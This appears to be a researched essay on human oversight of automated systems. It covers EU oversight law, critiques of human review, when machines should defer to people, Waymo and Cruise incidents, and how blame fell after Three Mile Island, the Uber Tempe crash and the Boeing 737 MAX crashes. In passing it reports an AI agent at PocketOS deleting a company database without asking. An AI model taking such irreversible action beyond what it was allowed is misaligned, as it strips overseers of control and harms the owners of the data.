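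Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This rule may apply to a bank that lets a program refuse loans without human involvement.

The EU's AI Act goes further in describing what the human should be able to do. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the circumstances, overseers must be able to:

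- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The National Law Review reports that the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For high-risk AI built into products, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies.

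Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that such laws can work as intended. He examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them into three approaches:

| Approach | Number of policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machines | 20 | Organisations can avoid the rule by adding a person who approves everything |
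| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | People often override the machine in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients have not reliably improved decisions |

Human reviewers are usually expected to have the power to override the system, understand how it works, and consider other information. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong suggestions, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training. He also sees one of Bainbridge's ironies in government, where employees often have to check an algorithm that predicts better than they do.

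His more serious charge is that rules requiring human review can make a program seem acceptable without fixing the unreliability or unfairness that makes it unfit to decide alone. The rules can also shift responsibility from the officials who chose the program to the staff who have to use it.

Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a written warning about the program and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so courts have no reason to use scores that aren't allowed to change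 any.

Green's evidence is better on how people review than on the effects of the laws. He did not compare outcomes in places with and without oversight rules, so the claim about legitimacy rests on documents, individual cases and reasoning. Most of his experimental evidence concerns simple predictions, such as risk scores, though the 2026 results on generative AI support the same conclusion.

These laws also serve purposes other than accuracy. Someone refused a benefit may want a person to hear about an unusual circumstance that the program never considered, and may value that hearing even if it doesn't make the agency more accurate overall. Green accepts that some decisions need human judgement. He argues that if a program leaves out something essential, the agency should improve it or stop using it, because a reviewer who has seen its score is likely to give too much weight to what the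 score measures.

He proposes that an agency be required to justify an algorithm's use in writing before adopting it, and to provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, whereas most current rules assume that a reviewer will help. He does not propose leaving algorithms to decide alone.

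### When oversight can work

Sterz and colleagues reply to critics of oversight that it can work if the overseer meets four conditions:

- Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work, or an objection that managers always ignore, gives no such power.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to see the risk and choose a suitable response.
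- Self-control: the overseer is able to make a decision and carry it out, which exhaustion or a hopelessly dull job can prevent.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A recruiter with a hiring target may not want to reopen a doubtful rejection.

The chemical plant's operator was asked to approve each change to the cooling valve. The operator could meet the other three conditions and still lack epistemic access, because the only temperature reading was false.

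The list in Article 14 has gaps when judged by these conditions. It covers understanding the system's output but not its input, and a reviewer who does not know what data went in may be unable to recognise a bad result. It mentions automation bias but not exhaustion, low motivation or other biases. Some requirements are also much less specific than others, since a stop button is concrete while a proper understanding of the system's limits could mean almost anything.

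An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) supports the emphasis on real choice. Participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash, than those who had one. These findings concern how people perceive their role, so they do not show that a meaningful choice would have prevented the crash.

Gaube and colleagues build on the four conditions and add that no single reviewer should have to do everything. They divide oversight into at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist provides real-time oversight by correcting individual reports as they come in. Developers provide systemic oversight by looking for changes in the program's performance across many patients and retraining it if necessary. A compliance officer uses patient reports to enforce legal and contractual duties.

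Checking a system's outputs in aggregate can reveal errors that no one could see by reviewing them one at a time. Suppose a hiring program rejects 30% of qualified women and 20% of equally qualified men. Each rejection may look reasonable, and a recruiter could read hundreds without noticing a pattern, but comparing rejection rates across several thousand applicants would reveal it. This would help the applicants already rejected only if someone reopened their cases.

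Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three goals for oversight, in order of increasing difficulty: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together than either the person or the system could alone. The results on combinations of people and AI count most directly against achieving the last goal. An employer could miss that goal and still have a reviewer who catches some dangerous errors.

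To make their framework practical, they wrote a template in which an organisation records who monitors what, what information they receive and how they can intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other, which could also make a second crew member less useful. These planning exercises show that the template can help expose a poor design, but they didn't test whether overseers who use it catch more errors.

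The evidence therefore supports the four conditions more strongly as reasons why oversight fails than as a way to make it succeed. The conditions are also matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much knowledge or power is enough, because that depends on the system and the risk. Once Article 14 applies, European courts may have to decide this case by case.

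## When should a machine stop and ask for help?

Reviewing everything a machine does tires people out, and most of what they review is fine. The alternative is to let the machine work alone and ask a person only about difficult cases, as driverless taxis and many AI agents already do. This saves people a great deal of attention, but they then see only the cases the machine selects.

### Weighing the cost of a question

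Suppose a machine has a decision to make. Let *p* be the chance that it is wrong if it decides alone, *q* the chance that a person is wrong if it asks, *L* the cost of an error, and *c* the cost of asking, including the person's time and any delay. Deciding alone costs *pL* on average. Asking and following the answer costs *qL* + *c*. Asking therefore pays when *pL* is greater than *qL* + *c*, which rearranges to:

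*p* − *q* > *c*/*L*

Say an AI agent is ordering a spare part and isn't sure which of two models fits. It has a 10% chance of being wrong, and an experienced mechanic has a 2% chance. A wrong order costs $500, and asking takes $5 of the mechanic's time. The agent should ask, because the 8-percentage-point difference in error rates is greater than *c*/*L*, the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error, which is 1%. Asking costs $15 on average ($10 from the mechanic's occasional errors plus the $5), compared with $50 for going ahead alone. If a wrong order cost only $40, *c*/*L* would be 12.5%, and the agent should place the order without asking.

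Whether a machine should ask for help depends on how much the person's answer would improve the outcome, not only on how sure the machine is. If the machine and the mechanic would each be wrong 10% of the time, asking costs $5 and gains nothing. But an agent that is 98% sure should still ask before deleting a company's live database if the person is 99% reliable, because lowering the chance of a huge loss by one percentage point is worth far more than a few minutes of someone's time.

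### Knowing when you might be wrong

The rule depends on the machine's chance of error, *p*, in the particular case, not on its average. A machine is well calibrated if, for example, about one in ten of the decisions it gives a 10% chance of error turn out to be wrong. The chemical plant's controller could not have met this standard, because its reading matched its target perfectly and any estimate based on that reading would have put *p* close to zero while the mixture overheated. In unanticipated failures, whatever corrupts the decision often corrupts the machine's estimate of *p* too.

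Designers can partly get around this with triggers that don't depend on *p*, such as making a machine ask for help whenever two sensors disagree or before any action it cannot undo. The second trigger works because designers can often judge *L* in advance, even when they cannot foresee what will go wrong.

The rule also works only if the person can answer well and is free to do so. Someone who approves almost everything has a *q* nearly as high as the machine's *p*, and in Anthropic's test of permission requests, people let through about 86% of the dangerous commands. If ten other machines are waiting, *c* includes the time spent in the queue. Each new question also delays every machine behind it, so a machine that counts only its own wait will ask too often.

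### From rejecting cases to deferring to people

Engineers first worked out a version of the rule for programs that read printed characters. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow analysed a program that could refuse to classify a doubtful character. The best policy is to reject a character whenever the chance of misreading it exceeds a fixed threshold. If correct readings carry no penalty, that threshold is *c*/*L*. This is the rule above with *q* set to zero, which assumes that whoever handles the rejected characters never makes a mistake.

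In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed "learning to defer", which means training a program to account for the strengths and weaknesses of the person who will take over. For example, a program might misread 20% of both chest and knee scans, while the radiologist working with it misreads 5% of chest scans and 30% of knee scans. If the program deferred based only on its own uncertainty, it would treat both kinds of scan alike. If it had learned to defer, it would pass the chest scans to the radiologist and keep the knee scans. With equal numbers of each, the combined error rate would be 12.5%, compared with 20% for the program alone and 17.5% for the radiologist alone.

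Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave a practical way to train such a program in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). They add "defer" to the program's list of possible answers. In training, the program gets credit for the correct label and also for "defer" if the expert got that example right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, it learns to defer when the expert is more likely to be right, which is the basic rule when asking has no downside. But the training data record the expert's past performance, so the program won't detect that a new, tired or overloaded team has a different *q*.

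With AI agents, the uncertainty is often about what the user wants rather than which label is correct. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents programming tasks with details missing and let them ask questions. The answers helped a lot, but the models had trouble telling incomplete instructions from complete ones, so they were bad at deciding when to ask. Newer models may do better.

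The two deleted databases show that both halves of the rule matter. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database without asking. Alexey Grigorev's agent asked first, but he approved the deletion by mistake.

### What Waymo's remote agents do

The best-documented case of machines asking for help is Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet. Its cars operate at Level 4, so no one on board has to be ready to drive. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote agents who respond when a car sends a question but do not watch the cars continuously. The car can use or reject their advice. In February, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which gave more than 400,000 rides a week.

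Senator Edward Markey's office has published a longer letter from Waymo, along with letters from other companies, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks. Waymo told the senator that the questions range from whether a car is clean to how it might get around an obstacle. The average wait for an answer is "a matter of seconds", and the car usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives. About half of the agents work in the Philippines, but only staff in the United States deal with collisions and the police. No agent can drive a car remotely, though Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. At the time of the letter, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

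*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, summarises seven companies' replies to his letters. The findings come from his office and not from a committee, though they are often called Senate findings. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help. Waymo was the only one with agents overseas and the only one where a large share of agents lacked a US driving licence. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph.

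The office also objects to slow connections. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to its foreign ones. But the research the office cites on dangerous delays is about driving a car remotely, where a tenth of a second matters much more than it does for a question that takes several seconds to answer.

Companies' refusal to disclose how often their cars ask for help is the more serious finding. Without those figures, outsiders can't work out how much a company's cars depend on people, or how many would get stuck if they all needed help at once.

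### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions had to wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

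The car then sent a remote agent the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus.

The car had already done the right thing, and asking for help led it into a mistake. Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. That is fair, though a car can check some advice more easily than other advice. If an agent suggests a path that a cyclist is blocking, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. Here the agent answered a question that the car had been unable to settle itself, so rejecting the answer would have meant relying on the car's own uncertain assessment over the agent's.

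It might still have been right to do so, because waiting needlessly loses perhaps a minute, while going too soon could kill a child. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car estimates a 90% chance that a bus's signals are active, and that agents answer this kind of question correctly 98% of the time. In 1,000 such situations, the signals are active in 900, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 18 of those. The signals are off in the other 100, and agents correctly answer "No" in 98. So 18 of the 116 "No" answers are wrong, and even after a "No" from a very reliable agent, the car should still estimate about a 16% chance that children are getting on the bus.

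With a risk that high, the car should keep waiting or ask someone else. A "Yes" would need no second opinion, because acting on it would do little harm even if it were wrong. The simple rule doesn't account for this difference because it treats all errors as equally harmful and assumes that the machine will follow any answer it gets. The NTSB's account does not show the car's level of confidence or why the agent answered as they did, and the board has not yet determined a probable cause.

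Waymo's problem with school buses involved its software as well as remote advice. By December 2025, Austin's school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing buses, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one case, a pupil was still in the road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes a defect in which cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus could set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. The recall covered 3,067 cars.

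Waymo said it had finished updating them on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the car in Austin asked its question. The safety agency opened an inquiry on 6 November this year into whether the fix worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 cars. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* notes that most of the reported violations happened after the update. Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation.

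### A surge of questions in San Francisco

The agent in Austin gave a quick but wrong answer. Three weeks earlier, many cars in San Francisco had waited too long for an answer.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new. They had worked well in smaller outages.

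A filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission gives the timeline. Lights began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning some cars to its depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park cars or call them back.

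Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and officially required outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that staff or emergency workers had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, which fits Waymo's figure. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably a count of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars there.

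The delays affected people who had nothing to do with Waymo. According to SFCTA, Waymo's cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and in one case spent 53 minutes on hold. So Waymo's staff were overwhelmed that evening by calls about the cars as well as requests for help from the cars themselves.

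The calculation below shows how this can happen. The numbers of cars and agents are Waymo's own from February 2026, but the request rates and the one-minute answer time are invented because Waymo does not publish the real figures.

| | Ordinary day | City-wide problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| How often each car asks | Once an hour | Every ten minutes |
| Requests per minute | 50 | 300 |
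| Agents needed, at one minute per answer | 50 | 300 |
| Agents on duty | About 70 | About 70 |
| Initial growth of the queue per minute | None | 230 |

On an ordinary day, 20 agents are free at any moment and cars rarely wait. The same staff can keep up until each car asks for help about once every 43 minutes, but if cars ask more often than that, the queue grows.

The queue eventually levels off, because cars waiting for an answer do not send new requests. It stops growing when the cars still driving send only 70 requests a minute, the most the agents can answer. If each car asks after ten minutes of driving, 700 cars are then moving and 2,300 are standing still, each waiting about 33 minutes for an answer. Doubling the number of agents would cut the number of stationary cars to 1,600. Halving how often the cars ask would have the same effect and would probably be much cheaper.

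The real blackout was less extreme than this, since it affected one city and many cars resolve their own questions, but it may have been worse in other ways. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can create "spiraling delays" beyond those caused by a shortage of staff. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another. In such a jam, agents may need to free one car before another can move, which is hard if the system treats each car separately. If blocked cars also send more questions, the result resembles a retry storm, in which the response to an overload adds to it.

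The basic rule helps to explain what went wrong. A confirmation that takes a few seconds can be worthwhile even if the car is nearly always right. If the car has to block a junction for half an hour while it waits, *c* is hundreds of times larger, and asking may no longer be worthwhile. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could often manage without help. But it would be risky to make cars less likely to ask whenever the queue is long, because the streets may be most chaotic then. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. He said the stalled cars appeared to result from an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, because Waymo could not help so many at once.

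Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests for help with dark traffic signals, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of them. These changes are sensible for the next power cut but may not help with other events that confuse many cars at once. Waymo's cars caused gridlock again during this year's Fourth of July celebrations. Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis blocking emergency workers (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

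### Where should a car wait?

A machine that asks for help has to do something while it waits for an answer. Aurora told Markey that if no one responds, its trucks should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Many of Waymo's cars waited at the junction instead. Smith argues that if a car simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs at Level 3, because it has not reached a safe state by itself.

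But moving out of the way can be much worse than staying put. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), it then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, with the woman pinned between its wheels. It dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

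Engineers at Exponent, a consultancy that investigated the crash, found three errors behind the car's decision to move, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own location. Pulling over is a reasonable response to a side impact from another car, because it gets a damaged vehicle out of traffic. The recovery rule worked as intended, but the car applied it after hitting a pedestrian.

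Asking a person before moving would have taken a few seconds, and a life was at stake. But nothing prompts a car to ask if it has misclassified the crash with high confidence. Designers could require every car to stay still after a collision until a person has looked at the cameras. That rule would have prevented the car from dragging the woman, but it could leave passengers stranded on a railway crossing or in front of fast traffic. Waymo told Markey that it designed its cars to pull over after a collision whether or not a person has confirmed that one occurred. This design does not depend on a quick answer, but the car must correctly identify what it has hit and where that person or object is now.

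People handled the aftermath badly. An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, released by Cruise (2024), found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators and city officials the next day. Staff played, or tried to play, a video of the crash, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. California suspended the company's permit for driverless cars three weeks later. The law firm did not assess whether the cars were safe.

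### Missed hazards and Waymo's crash record

Asking for help works only if the machine recognises that it has a problem. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had sometimes failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. One passenger said his car sped up as it passed construction signs. A car that does not recognise a closure may not ask for help, even when human agents are available.

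The problem continued after the recall. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, The Straits Times reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered active work zones. The cars still run on ordinary streets in California. Waymo says the construction incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It has restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it reviews its performance.

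Despite these cases, Waymo's crash figures suggest that its cars are safer overall than human drivers. The company told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. NPR reported similar company figures in December 2025, including 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and noted that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that the cars are safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more of them on the road, but that the rate per million miles is falling.

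Waymo chose how to make its comparison and has an interest in the result, but the difference is so large that moderate errors in the method would not reverse it. The result is also compatible with the failures in Austin and San Francisco. Human drivers crash mostly in familiar situations, through speeding, drink or inattention, and a car that avoids those crashes can have an excellent record and still mishandle a blackout. Crash statistics also leave out some of the harm, such as when a robotaxi delays an ambulance for 40 minutes, or drives past a school bus and happens to miss the children.

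## Who gets blamed after an accident?

When a Waymo car drives past a stopped school bus, the police have no driver to charge. Most automated systems, though, still have a person close to the controls. After an accident, that person is easy to identify and was often the last person who could have prevented it. Engineers, managers and regulators may have contributed as much to the harm, but they made their decisions elsewhere, months or years earlier.

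In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) gives this pattern its best-known name by comparing the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when a complex system fails, the operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation. She calls this a misattribution because the operator had only limited control over what the system did.

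### Three Mile Island

Elish's main historical case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The designers had planned for this failure, so the automation shut down the reactor and started a backup water supply.

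The plan failed because of two further problems. A maintenance worker had left valves on the backup pipes closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position. A relief valve then opened to reduce the pressure, as it should have, but jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The operators had no direct reading of how much water was left, so they inferred the amount from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water in the system. They switched off the remaining backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

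Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Twenty years later, a journalist said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left it alone. Elish accepts that their actions made the accident worse. She objects that this story leaves out the designers of the control room and the managers who kept the reactor running despite having known about the clogging for weeks. Like the night operator at the chemical plant, the reactor operators relied on a misleading instrument.

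She makes a good case that the operators had little chance of understanding what was happening. Her evidence about blame is thinner, since it consists of a few headlines and quotations. She also quotes a presidential commission's remark that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". The commission explained elsewhere in its report that it was also criticising the organisations that built, ran and regulated nuclear plants, so its verdict on the operators was milder than the quotation suggests.

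### Why Elish distinguishes this from scapegoating

A moral crumple zone can form without anyone wanting to shift the blame, as an accuser usually does in scapegoating. The rules for judging the system may leave the operator as the only part of it that can be at fault.

Elish gives the example of autopilot certification, in which regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. If the pilot then crashes, as happened on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot has met its standard and only the pilot appears to have failed. US regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying a computer does.

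Elish also discusses an accident that did not fit the pattern. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. Patients and families sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault, and because the technician had almost no way of knowing that anything was wrong.

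This implies that operators are most at risk of unfair blame when an accident makes the news immediately and they had some sign of trouble. The idea is useful because it can be tested against other cases, but Elish drew it from the same few accidents it explains.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

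The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the car discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber's engineers had also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

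The car detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. The engineers had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid braking for false alarms and to give the driver a chance to act. It would then brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. By then braking could not prevent one, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

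The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved the pedestrian, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on. The car missed her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British research centre's track test also found that the system would have avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

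Uber had weakened its human safeguards too. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, who had to both watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's.

She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. A streaming service's records show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before the impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

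| | What the NTSB found | Criminal consequences |
|---|---|---|
| The car | Never identified a pedestrian and did not brake hard | None possible |
| Uber | Contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and too little protection against complacency | No charge |
| Rafaela Vasquez | Probable cause: failed to monitor the road because her phone distracted her | Pleaded guilty to endangerment; three years' supervised probation |

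The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as contributing factors.

Sheila Polk, a prosecutor from a neighbouring county, reviewed the case because the local office had previously worked with Uber. Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but did not explain why. She also warned that the widely seen video of the crash probably did not show events accurately. It made the road look very dark, which favoured Vasquez. In a later test at the site, a police officer could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

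Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyers said that the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another phone. She had told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no such activity.

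### Was Vasquez a crumple zone?

The operators at Three Mile Island studied their instruments, but the readings were misleading. Vasquez, by contrast, had a clear view of the road, working brakes and at least three weeks' training, and Uber had forbidden its drivers to use phones. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, which would probably have been enough. A prosecutor told the court that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road. If she was watching television instead, that was worse than letting her attention drift, and it is fair to blame her for it.

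But Vasquez's fault doesn't reduce Uber's. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 drivers breaking its rule on phones, so it had good reason to think that its only human safeguard was unreliable. The NTSB described prolonged distraction like hers as a typical effect of automation complacency, and Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, called the crash predictable. Vasquez could deserve her conviction and still have drawn blame away from a company that deserved more than it received.

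Elish shows that attention quickly turned to the safety driver. Within days, as television stations replayed the film of her looking down, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. However, Elish wrote before the final investigation, and Uber did face some consequences. It settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona, according to Fortune (2019). It later put a second person back in each car and created an independent safety department.

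Criminal charges are also a poor measure of who deserves blame. Prosecutors had film of Vasquez looking away, while Uber's failings were spread over many people's decisions. The case therefore supports a weaker version of Elish's claim, in which an operator can have real control, misuse it, and still bear a larger share of the consequences than they had in causing the accident.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

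The pilots of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 had much less opportunity to prevent a crash than Vasquez did. In both crashes, which together killed 346 people, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise such a malfunction and cut power to the motor that was moving the tail.

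There were signs before the crashes that Boeing's safety analysis was optimistic in allowing pilots about four seconds to respond if MCAS activated by mistake. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a simulator session in which one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds. The real crews also faced several alarms at once, and Aerospace America reported that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to that combination. Flight Safety Foundation reported that Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said neither crew had responded as Boeing and the aviation regulator had expected.

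Some early commentators blamed the crews anyway. At a hearing in May 2019, Congressman Sam Graves said that pilots trained in the United States would have handled the emergency. That September the journalist and pilot William Langewiesche argued in the New York Times Magazine that poor airmanship was central to both crashes.

Those who blamed the pilots had some evidence. The day before the first crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, cut power to the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. But that crew had an extra pilot in the cockpit helping them. The crew in the second crash knew about the procedure because Boeing had publicised it after the first, and they did cut the power. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. A design is bad if it depends on an unusually quick or lucky crew, even if better pilots would sometimes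 survive.

The blame moved from the crews to the company. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and met certain conditions. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In 2025 the department offered a new deal without a guilty plea, and Boeing agreed to pay $444.5 million to a fund for the victims' families and a $243.6 million fine, and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

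Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that he wrote that the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but that he could not block it merely because he disagreed with the government. An appeals court rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and refused to rehear it in May, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, a Boeing technical pilot accused of deceiving the regulator. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

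Boeing has paid a lot of money, but no court has convicted the company or anyone in it over the crashes. The criminal charge concerned what Boeing told the regulator, not its decision to rely on pilots' reactions.

The Fifth Circuit's ruling in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributes the crashes to pilots' "unfamiliarity" with the changes to MCAS. That unfamiliarity could be a reason to blame the crews, or to blame Boeing for withholding the information from them. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, blames Boeing in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). He argues that if the company had been honest with the regulator, pilots would have received training that prevented both crashes.

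### The Post Office Horizon convictions

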